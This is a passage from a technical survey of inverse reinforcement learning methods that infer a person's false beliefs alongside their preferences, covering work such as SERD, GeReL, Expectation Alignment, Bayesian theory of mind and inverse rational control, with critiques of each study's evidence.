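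Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this into a general algorithm. The learner watches a person do several training tasks with known reward functions $R_i$. It looks for one set of subjective dynamics $T_H$, shared by all the tasks, that makes the person's actions as likely as possible:

$$\min_{Q_i,\,T_H}\; -\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

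$$\text{subject to}\quad Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T_H(s'\mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the softmax policy for the values $Q_i$, and $V_i(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_i(s,a)$. The first line favours values that explain the actions, and the constraint allows only values that some set of beliefs could produce. In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for breaking it. When there are too many states to list, they check the penalty at a sample of them. The problem doesn't include the next states that actually occurred, because they show what happened rather than what the person expected.

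One training task is not enough. The learner could then explain the behaviour by supposing that the person expects each chosen action to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, since the same button can't lead straight to all of them. Another remedy is to assume that the person has merely confused the effects of real actions:

$$T_H(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

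where $f(a'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that someone who chooses $a$ in state $s$ intends the effect of $a'$. The teammate at the hoist presses A and intends the effect of B.

Once the learner has $T_H$, it can use that model in ordinary IRL to infer the reward function for a new task. It can also correct the person's actions without knowing the reward. When the person chooses $a$, the learner uses $T_H$ to find the distribution over next states they expect, then carries out the action that gives the most similar distribution under the real dynamics. At the hoist, it would press B whenever the teammate pressed A.

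### Simulated users and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users whose beliefs they knew. In a seven-by-seven grid, they scrambled the user's beliefs about which direction each action moved it. The algorithm estimated these beliefs more accurately as the number of training tasks grew. Assuming that the user had confused the actions also helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but the effect varied when the scrambling differed from place to place. Another simulated user steered a point with arrow keys and ignored inertia, as people tend to do when they judge how projectiles move. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user believed the keys set the point's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration.

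They also used the grid to test preference inference. Standard IRL with the real dynamics failed to learn the rewards of a user with scrambled beliefs, but it learned them accurately when it used the estimated beliefs. A variant of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues report that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

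Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine tasks, one for each position of the flags, and each person played five unassisted rounds of each task. The learner estimated how much weight to put on each of 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters, and the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

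With the correction on, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often ($p<0.0001$ for both). They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. When the statement left out the word "intended", the rise from 4.83 to 5.50 was not significant.

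The study shows that the correction works, but it is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. In the published NIPS reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), one reviewer asked whether users might choose badly because of time pressure, even if they knew the dynamics. The question was about the grid, but it seems more pressing for Lunar Lander, where a player who understood the physics but reacted late could look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also allow that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the correction, but it could matter for inferring preferences. Slow reactions would not carry over to a task without time pressure, so a learner that had mistaken them for false beliefs would misread the person's choices there.

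The human experiment did not test preference inference, and another reviewer suggested adding a task, such as hovering, that would. The method separates beliefs from preferences by assuming that the person pursues the training reward. This is easy to arrange in a game with a score, but a reviewer asked how anyone would arrange it in a real application. The teammate at the hoist, for example, might also care about noise, back strain or the lunch break. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same during the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues fitted at most seven belief parameters in their continuous tasks.

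### Inferring beliefs and preferences from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do not require known goals. In their setting, the robot acts and a person rates it. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood, so it stays out of the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating, even though it cleaned as well as it could. To learn from such ratings, the robot has to infer both what the owner wants and what the owner thinks it can do.

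Their method, GeReL, assumes that the person imagines how the robot ought to behave and marks it down for departing from this. The person has reward weights $w$ and believes in transition probabilities $\Theta$. Together these determine a softmax policy $\pi_{w,\Theta}$, the behaviour the person expects. The predicted rating of a demonstration $\zeta$ with $n$ steps is

$$\hat\gamma_\zeta=\gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{w,\Theta}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n}$$

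where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating. If the person would have given the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6 and the predicted rating is 6 out of 10. The actual rating varies around this prediction with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over preferences and beliefs. Writing $\Gamma$ for the ratings and $Z$ for the demonstrations,

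$$p(w,\Theta\mid\Gamma,Z)\;\propto\;p(w)\,p(\Theta)\prod_{\zeta\in Z}\mathcal N\big(\gamma_\zeta;\,\hat\gamma_\zeta,\,\sigma^2\big)$$

The prior on the weights is Gaussian. Each believed distribution over next states has a Dirichlet prior, which works much like starting a tally with a few invented counts for each outcome.

Computing this posterior exactly would mean planning for every possible combination of weights and beliefs. GeReL approximates it with a simpler distribution, $q(w\mid\mu)\,q(\Theta\mid\alpha)$, made of a Gaussian with an adjustable mean $\mu$ and Dirichlet distributions with adjustable counts $\alpha$. This is called variational inference. The learner adjusts $\mu$ and $\alpha$ to maximise

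$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(\Gamma\mid Z,w,\Theta)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the approximation predicts the ratings, and the other two penalise it for moving away from the priors. In each round, the learner draws samples of weights and beliefs, plans with each sample, and predicts the ratings. It then moves $\mu$ in the direction

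$$\nabla_\mu\mathcal L=\mathbb E_q\Big[\nabla_\mu\log q(w\mid\mu)\,\big(\log p(\Gamma\mid Z,w,\Theta)+\log p(w)-\log q(w\mid\mu)\big)\Big]$$

which shifts the distribution towards samples that predicted the ratings well. The rule for $\alpha$ has the same form. Estimates of this kind are noisy, so GeReL subtracts a correlated quantity whose average is zero, which steadies them without biasing them. The learner never has to differentiate through the planning step, as SERD does.

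The approximation treats $w$ and $\Theta$ as independent, so it can't represent the trade-off between stronger preferences and stronger beliefs and will tend to understate the uncertainty.

### Reversed directions in a simulated grid

Gong and Zhang simulated a person who rates a robot in a seven-by-seven grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one test the person believed up and down were swapped, and in another they mixed up all four directions. The table gives the distance between the learned and true rewards. GeReL− is GeReL with the person's beliefs fixed at the true dynamics.

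| Method | Beliefs the method assumes | Error, up and down reversed | Error, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Learned from ratings | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | Learned from ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL− | True dynamics | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | True dynamics | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With up and down reversed, the two methods that used the robot's true dynamics learned reversed preferences and so favoured the wrong corner. Adapted SERD found the right pattern of rewards but made the differences between them too small, which Gong and Zhang attribute to its softer form of planning. The simulated person used a reward function and a false belief of the kind GeReL estimates, so the test shows that the fitting works but not whether real people rate robots this way.

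### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang's user study used a robot that fetches coffee for someone in an office. When it rains, the robot can get wet or hold an umbrella, but the umbrella may make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a wheeled robot and others a humanoid, and both robots gave the same demonstrations. Gong and Zhang set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill.

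The researchers recruited 20 people online for each robot and kept 12 in each group after removing those who answered in under three minutes or failed to give the lowest rating to a robot that acted at random. Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought an umbrella was more likely to cause a spill with the humanoid than with the wheeled robot (3.58 against 2.92, $p=0.047$), but the opposite was true. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, $p=0.027$).

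Each participant then rated seven demonstrations. The humanoid received low ratings for going out in the rain without an umbrella and for carrying one in the sun. GeReL inferred from the ratings that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, which matched their answers. GeReL− inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

Here is an invented example of how this reversal can happen. Let $c$ be the penalty for a wet robot, let the penalty for a spill be 10, and let $q$ be the probability that the umbrella causes a spill. The log-odds of favouring the umbrella are $c-10q$. Suppose they equal 1 in both groups.

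| Robot | Believed $q$ | Inferred $c$ using beliefs | True $q$ | Inferred $c$ using the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Wheeled | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 4 |

People who favour the umbrella despite expecting spills must care a lot about keeping the robot dry. A learner that uses the humanoid's true, low spill rate instead of the rate they expect will conclude that they care little, because the umbrella then appears to carry little risk of spills.

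This is striking evidence that ignoring beliefs can reverse a comparison, but the study was small. Twelve people per robot each rated seven demonstrations (Gong's dissertation says eight), and the reversal is in the order of two group averages. The only check on the inferred preferences was each person's answer to one question. The experimenters chose the "true" spill rates, so GeReL− had a perfect model by definition, which a robot in a real office would not have.

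GeReL uses its rating formula and its priors to separate beliefs from preferences. Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies only when the mapping from a person's beliefs and preferences to their judgements is unknown, and GeReL assumes a known mapping. They accept that many combinations of beliefs and preferences can still fit the ratings, and that having to learn the beliefs makes this ambiguity worse. In the umbrella example, the ratings fix only $c-10q$, so the separate estimates of $c$ and $q$ depend on the priors. With seven ratings per person, the priors probably have a large effect on how GeReL separates beliefs from preferences.

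Some situations reveal the preference more directly. If the load is already at the top of the hoist and the teammate presses neither button, they probably want it there, whatever they think the buttons do (unless they think neither works).

### Assuming that the expert is right

A learner can also start from the assumption that an expert's beliefs are roughly correct. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the prior. Their learner chooses a reward function and subjective dynamics to maximise

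$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log T_H(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the beliefs and rewards explain the expert's choices. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what really happened, and $\lambda$ sets how accurate the learner assumes the expert's beliefs are. Without the second term, the learner can't tell whether the expert chose an action because its result was valuable or because the expert was too optimistic about the result.

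In simple cases, the size of $\lambda$ makes no difference. On the ridged floor, some penalty will explain the teammate's choices perfectly whatever spill probability the learner picks. The second term alone therefore determines that probability, which equals the observed spill rate however small $\lambda$ is. The prior removes the ambiguity by assuming that the teammate has no false belief. The size of $\lambda$ matters when the reward function is too restricted to explain the choices by itself.

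Wei and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ in a five-by-five grid, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 10, the learner placed high rewards only near the goal. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it spread them over squares much further away and inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal.

The method was designed more for performance than for inferring beliefs. When $\lambda$ is large, the estimated dynamics must match the data where data exist. Where there are none, the fit favours the expert's choices by predicting bad outcomes for the alternatives, so the learner plans as if untried actions had the worst plausible results. This is useful for a robot that can learn only from recordings, because it keeps the robot away from untested actions. But we learn little from it about the expert, who may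 have avoided the ramp behind the workshop for no particular reason.

Accurate dynamics matter a great deal for this purpose. Wei and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,(C+1)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_T}$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors in the estimated policy and dynamics, $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards, and $C$ limits how much more often the learner visits any state and action than the expert does. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor on the policy error is 100, and the one on the dynamics term is about 10,000 before counting $C$ and $R_{\max}$.

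Wei and colleagues' two algorithms outperformed the competing methods on six of nine simulated locomotion tests, with ten expert trajectories for each test. The experts were skilled, so the prior was appropriate. The paper leaves biased demonstrators to future work. A strong version of the same prior would guarantee the wrong answer for the teammate at the miswired hoist.

### Comparing clips that show the outcome

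Actions show what a person expected to happen, but a person can also judge something that has already happened. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study a learner that shows someone two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. What the learner can infer depends on how people score a clip. Marklund and Van Roy compare three possibilities:

| Score | Formula for a clip that ends in state $s_T$ | What the person judges |
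|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)$ | Only what the clip shows |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t\big[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]$ | How good the decisions were |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | What the clip shows, plus the prospects at its end |

In one example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure, to the left edge of the grid, and the other shows two steps towards it. Partial return favours the first clip because it is shorter, but a sensible person would probably not choose on that basis. Someone might still prefer the first clip if they wrongly believed that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. A learner that interpreted this choice as based on cumulative advantage, and assumed that the person knew how movement in the grid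 works, would infer a large reward at the left edge.

With the bootstrapped return, the learner fits $R$ and $V$ together and doesn't require $V$ to be accurate. The person's mistaken hopes for the left edge go into $V$. The robot then discards $V$ and plans with $R$ and the true dynamics.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, using one fixed idea of how the future unfolds. In that imagined future, the starting point can't affect the long-run average, which excludes someone who thinks one slip would put the robot out of work permanently while a careful robot would keep working forever. Under these conditions, if a pair $(R,V)$ reproduces all the person's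 choices between clips, then $R$ ranks complete futures correctly.

The idea is easiest to see with clips that end in the same state, because the two $V$ terms cancel. Suppose the robot shows the teammate two clips that both end with the paint in the workshop and a clean floor. In one, paint spills and somebody mops it up. In the other, nothing spills but the trip takes longer. The teammate's choice depends on how bad they consider a spill and how much they value time, not on how often they think paint spills. If they are indifferent when the second trip is slower by 30 times the usual time saving, a spill is 30 times as bad for them as losing that saving.

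In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. When the clips were only three states long and never ended in the same place, it needed about 15,000 choices from each person to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clips that did end in the same place sped up learning, especially when the person's expectations of the future strongly influenced their choices. No real person could answer 15,000 questions about one small grid, so a practical version would need a more compact way to represent rewards and values.

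The result also depends on people really scoring clips this way. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people use cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models recovers their preferences. GeReL's rating formula is close to cumulative advantage. Under a softmax with $\beta=1$, the logarithm of a predicted rating, as a fraction of the maximum, is

$$\log\frac{\hat\gamma_\zeta}{\gamma_{\max}}=\frac1n\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]$$

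with the values computed from the person's beliefs. Someone who rates this way gives a robot no credit for a lucky result and no blame for an unlucky spill. Someone who uses the bootstrapped return gives both.

Gong's dissertation uses another rule for choices between clips. A clip's score is its total reward plus the logarithm of the probability that the person would have assigned to its events, so people mark down whatever surprises them. A user who expected the delivery robot to hit somebody in a crowd would mark down a clip in which it got through safely. Gong reports that the method outperformed one that ignored beliefs, but the tests used simulated people who followed rules Gong had written. Which of these methods is safe to use depends on which rule real people follow, and that is a question about psychology. Marklund and Van Roy point to earlier experiments in which rewards learned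 from people's choices included anticipated future rewards, which is evidence against the partial return but doesn't show which of the other rules is correct.

### Objectives written for a different robot

People sometimes tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that false beliefs affect these functions too, because people write them expecting the robot to respond in a certain way. The teammate at the hoist wants the load at the top, believes that A raises it, and gives the robot one point for each press of A. The robot earns its points by pressing A, which lowers the load.

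Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what the person wants as a set of expectations, each limiting the share of time the robot spends in certain states. "Never go there" means a share of zero, and "get there at some point" means a share above zero. A reward function satisfies the person if, in the world as they imagine it, every policy they think the robot might choose meets all the expectations. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real world breaks an expectation.

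Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function works both in the world as a person believes it to be and in the real world. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, but the person has them the wrong way round. Any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the world the person believes in gives the wrong behaviour in the real one. This depends on the robot being unable to act after it reaches either state, so that the reward can attach only to pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would have worked in both worlds. But people often reward the means instead of the end, and Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people build their own solutions into the rewards they write.

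Their robot therefore tries to recover the person's expectations instead of maximising the written reward. It first solves the task in the world as the person imagines it. States that every optimal policy visits there might be goals, and states that none visits might be forbidden. At the hoist, the teammate imagines the load at the top and never at the bottom, so the robot looks for a way to do the same in reality and presses B. If it can't visit every possible goal and avoid every possibly forbidden state, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict.

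On five kinds of grid with up to 144 squares, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. The new method broke no expectations, as its design guarantees when the answers are truthful. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about a true one, asked no questions and broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

That guarantee also requires the robot to know exactly what the person believes about the world, including every false belief about the hoist. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning these beliefs with methods like those of Reddy and colleagues or Gong and Zhang. The robot would then need either tasks where it already knew what the person wanted, or priors good enough for it to tell a false belief from an unusual preference.

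## When the observed agent sees only part of the world

A teammate needs gloves. A thin pair lies on the bench, but the teammate walks across the workshop to a cupboard, finds it empty, and returns to put on the thin pair. The robot already knew that the cupboard was empty. If it assumes that the teammate knew this too, it can explain the trip only as a mistake or a preference for walking. The obvious explanation is that the teammate wanted something they thought was inside.

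At the miswired hoist, the teammate was wrong about what actions do. Here they know what opening a door does, but they can't see through it. The robot has an advantage in this case because it can often tell what the teammate can see, and so work out how their belief changes as they move around.

### Acting on a belief state

The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the acting agent cannot see the full state. The agent receives observations instead. Write $O_H(o\mid s',a)$ for the probability it gives to observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. It summarises everything it has observed so far in a belief state $b$, which assigns each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

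$$b'(s')=\frac{O_H(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T_H(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, $O_H$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the teammate thinks there is a 60% chance that the cupboard contains thick gloves. The door has a frosted panel, through which they would notice a dark shape 90% of the time if the gloves were there and 30% of the time if not. Their belief that the gloves are there rises to 82% if they notice a shape and falls to 18% if they don't.

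The belief state contains all that the agent knows about the state, so the agent can plan as if beliefs were the states of an ordinary MDP:

$$Q_R(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\max_{a'}Q_R(b'_{a,o},a')$$

The second term gives information a value. Opening the cupboard helps the teammate choose well afterwards, even though it changes nothing in the workshop. Without this term, a learner would have to treat every look into a cupboard as a sign that the teammate likes looking into cupboards.

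To run the model backwards, the learner puts a prior on the agent's initial belief $b_0$ as well as on the reward function, and sums over what the agent may have observed:

$$P(R,b_0\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(b_0)\sum_{o_{1:n}}\prod_{t=1}^{n}O_H(o_t\mid s_t,a_{t-1})\,\pi_R(a_t\mid b_t)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is a softmax policy over $Q_R(b_t,\cdot)$, and $b_t$ is the belief the agent would hold after its first $t$ observations. If the agent's position determines what it sees, only one sequence of observations is possible and the sum reduces to a single term.

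This looks like another case in which behaviour reveals only a product. Suppose thick gloves are worth $w$ more than thin ones, the trip costs 1, and the teammate thinks the cupboard holds a thick pair with probability $q$. With $\beta=1$, the log-odds of making the trip are $qw-1$. If the teammate goes on 73% of days, then $qw=2$, which could mean a strong preference and a low $q$, or a weaker preference and a higher $q$. But on some days both pairs are in plain sight on the bench, so $q$ doesn't affect the choice. If the teammate picks the thick pair on 98% of those days, then $w=4$, so $q=0.5$. The learner can therefore infer an agent's preferences from choices between things the agent can see, then use those preferences to infer the agent's beliefs from choices about hidden things.

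### The student and the food trucks

Cognitive scientists have used this kind of inference, which they call Bayesian theory of mind, to explain how people work out what others believe and want. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested it with stories about a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican).

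The student leaves an office and can see the Korean food truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Which truck does the student like best?

Most people answer that the student likes the Mexican truck best, even though it isn't there. Six rankings of the trucks are possible. Walking past the Korean truck rules out the two that put it first, because a student who liked it best would have stopped. Turning back rules out every ranking that puts Lebanese above Korean. The only ranking left is Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. We can also infer that the student thought there was a fair chance of finding the Mexican truck, since otherwise the walk wouldn't have been worth the effort.

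Baker and colleagues express this argument in a probabilistic model. They assume that the student sees everything in the line of sight, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, loses a little utility with each step and follows a softmax policy. The model's prior is roughly uniform over a grid of the student's possible preferences and initial beliefs.

Sixteen people watched 73 animated scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw an agent's paths through a building with three food carts, but could not see the carts. They knew the agent's order of preference and had to work out where each cart stood. In one scenario, the agent looks north, goes to look west, then returns north. People concluded that the second-best cart was in the north and that the favourite was in the west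 but closed.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's average judgements.

| Model | Preferences | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

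The model was also worse at judging preferences when it assumed that the agent knew the true state. Standard IRL would make the same error about the gloves. Judging beliefs from motion cues worked almost as well as using the full model, but it required fitting ten weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

The correlation for preferences is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's judgements of preference hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relation to those judgements. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent.

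More importantly, the student was not real, so the experiments measure only how well the model matches onlookers' judgements, which can be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that judgements of this kind may well be correct, because people probably do plan efficiently when they walk towards food. They accept that onlookers might also assume efficient planning where people plan badly.

The second experiment also suggests a use for these methods in teams. A robot that knows what its teammate wants can infer from the teammate's route what lies behind the pallets, where only the teammate can see.

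People also describe one another's beliefs in words. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that infers an agent's goals, beliefs and plans from its actions, then evaluates statements about what the agent believes. The model fitted human judgements much better than models that relied on logical deduction or ignored the agent's plans. A robot might use a similar model to interpret a supervisor's remark that the teammate "thinks the gloves are in the cupboard".

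### Ignorance or temptation

A detour can have causes other than a mistaken hope. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The direct route passes a doughnut shop, so they may have been avoiding temptation. But the long route passes a noodle shop that has closed, so they may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

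Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by $d$ steps counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k=1$ and steps of a day, \$100 now beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55. Seen from a month away, the order reverses, since \$100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and \$110 after 31 days is worth 3.44. Such a person will make plans and then abandon them. The expected utility of an action becomes

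$$EU_d(b,a)=\mathbb E_{s\sim b}\Big[\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb E\big[EU_{d+1}(b',a')\big]\Big]$$

where $U$ is the reward function and $a'$ is the agent's prediction of its own next action. A "naive" agent predicts that it will go on discounting as it does today, so it sets off for the café by the direct route and ends up eating doughnuts. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this and goes round.

The learner then jointly infers the reward function, the initial belief, the discount rate $k$, the noise in the agent's choices, and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or not subject to temptation. After a single detour, the posterior links how much the person likes noodles to whether they thought the noodle shop was open. If they were confident it was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they thought it was closed, the detour provides no information about their liking for noodles.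 A learner that reported only the average liking for noodles would lose this link.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason the same way by asking 40 of them to explain the detour in their own words, and another 31 to explain why someone had headed for the café and stopped for doughnuts. In both cases, the model's three most plausible kinds of explanation were also the three that people gave most often. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation.

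In a further test, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts twice and go round to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so. The reported margin of error is 7 points either way, so the participants' answers are consistent with an even split. They still show that many people don't simply count choices. A learner that ignored temptation would have inferred from the same three episodes that the person preferred doughnuts.

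Evans and colleagues again judge the inferences against other people's opinions, a limitation they list as a priority for further work. Their scenes are also small enough for the computer to go through a grid of possible agents one by one.

### Solving a family of agents in advance

Going through possible agents one by one is slow because the learner has to solve a POMDP for each, and beliefs vary continuously even when there are only a few states. Neuroscientists who study animal behaviour have developed a method that avoids this, called inverse rational control. It assumes that an animal acts optimally for the world it believes it is in. The experimenter knows the world's true parameters $\phi$, but the animal acts on its own parameters $\theta$, which include its rewards and its assumptions about how the world changes and how reliable its senses are.

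In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) train two neural networks before they look at any behaviour. One network chooses actions and the other estimates values. Both take $\theta$ and the current belief as inputs, and each training episode uses a new random $\theta$. After training, the networks can produce near-optimal behaviour for any agent in the family, such as one that overestimates its own speed or one that gives little weight to what it sees.

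The learner then searches for the member of the family that best explains the recorded behaviour. It can't see the noisy signals inside the animal's head, so it simulates $L$ possible sequences of them, computes the beliefs that each would have produced, and looks for

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log O\big(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta\big)+\log\pi\big(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta\big)\Big]$$

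The first term measures how plausible the imagined signals are for an agent with these senses, and the second measures how likely an agent with the resulting beliefs would be to act as the animal did. Because the networks accept any $\theta$, the learner can improve its estimate step by step without planning again.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A "firefly" blinks briefly somewhere on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. With no landmarks, the agent can judge its position only by adding up its own motion from the flow of the ground's texture, so it grows less certain as it travels. From 500 attempts, each with roughly 5 to 15 time points, the method closely recovered a simulated agent's parameters, including how strongly the agent thought its controls turned it and moved it forward. The error fell as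 the inverse square root of the number of attempts, so four times as much data halved it. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, had reported accurate recovery in this task and in a version where the agent could only move along a line.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) presented the first version of the approach, using a foraging task. Food appeared and disappeared at random in two boxes, and a coloured light on each box gave an unreliable hint about whether food was inside. The simulated agent misjudged how often food appeared and vanished. In one box, food appeared with probability 0.15 at each step and vanished with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. It also incurred a penalty of 0.3 each time it pressed the button to open a box. After 5,000 time steps, the learner had approximately recovered the agent's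 beliefs and penalties.

The fitted agent was still more optimistic about food than the real one, and it disliked pressing the button more. These two errors offset each other, so both agents pressed the button about equally often, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited similar times between presses. The trade-off between $q$ and $w$ appears again here, even though the learner had the right model and a good deal of data. An error of this size matters little for predicting the agent in the same cage, but it would matter if someone used the inferred dislike of pressing to decide how many buttons the next cage should have.

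Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that separating beliefs from rewards through inverse rational control is an ill-posed problem in general, but becomes solvable when the model is sufficiently constrained. A handful of parameters must account for what the agent does under thousands of different beliefs, and few combinations of values can do so. Whoever defines the family of models chooses that constraint. In all three papers, the simulated agent belonged to the family that the learner searched, and Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to real data would not prove that a real animal belongs to the family it was fitted with. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extends the approach further into neuroscience, where researchers can look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity.

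### Learning the model from examples

Inverse planning requires someone to write down how the agent perceives, updates its beliefs and plans. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to do the inference instead. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places of six kinds, analogous to restaurants or shops in a real town. All the places are open, but each pedestrian wrongly believes some are closed.

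The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place and whether they believe it to be open, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path alone. The main clue to a false belief is a change of habit. If someone used to visit a place often and has stopped, they may think it has closed. (They may also have gone off it, but the simulated pedestrians never change their tastes.)

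A network forced to predict through explicit beliefs and preferences was almost as accurate as a similar network without that constraint, and it lets a user edit a belief and see what changes. When Doering and colleagues marked a place as closed in a pedestrian's beliefs, the network gave that place a lower probability of being the destination, though they describe the effect as complex. Training required the true beliefs and preferences of every pedestrian, which only a simulator can supply. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would identify those beliefs and preferences.

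Language models offer another source of knowledge about how people act. *MMToM-QA* (2024) keeps the structure of inverse planning, with a goal in place of the reward function and beliefs about where each object is. Instead of computing the agent's policy with a planner, it uses the probability that a language model assigns to the observed action, given a description of the state, the goal and the belief. This avoids solving a POMDP for a whole flat with many cupboards.

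Someone still has to decide which goals and beliefs to consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this to a language model as well. The model proposes which mental states matter in a situation and what values they could take, then estimates the probabilities that inverse planning needs. If the answer remains too uncertain, the system adds mental states or looks further back in time. This addresses a weakness of the robot that could not infer that a cupboard was locked because nobody had listed that possibility. But the learner now depends on the language model's assumptions about how people usually behave, which may not fit an unusual teammate.

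### Predicting what a teammate knows

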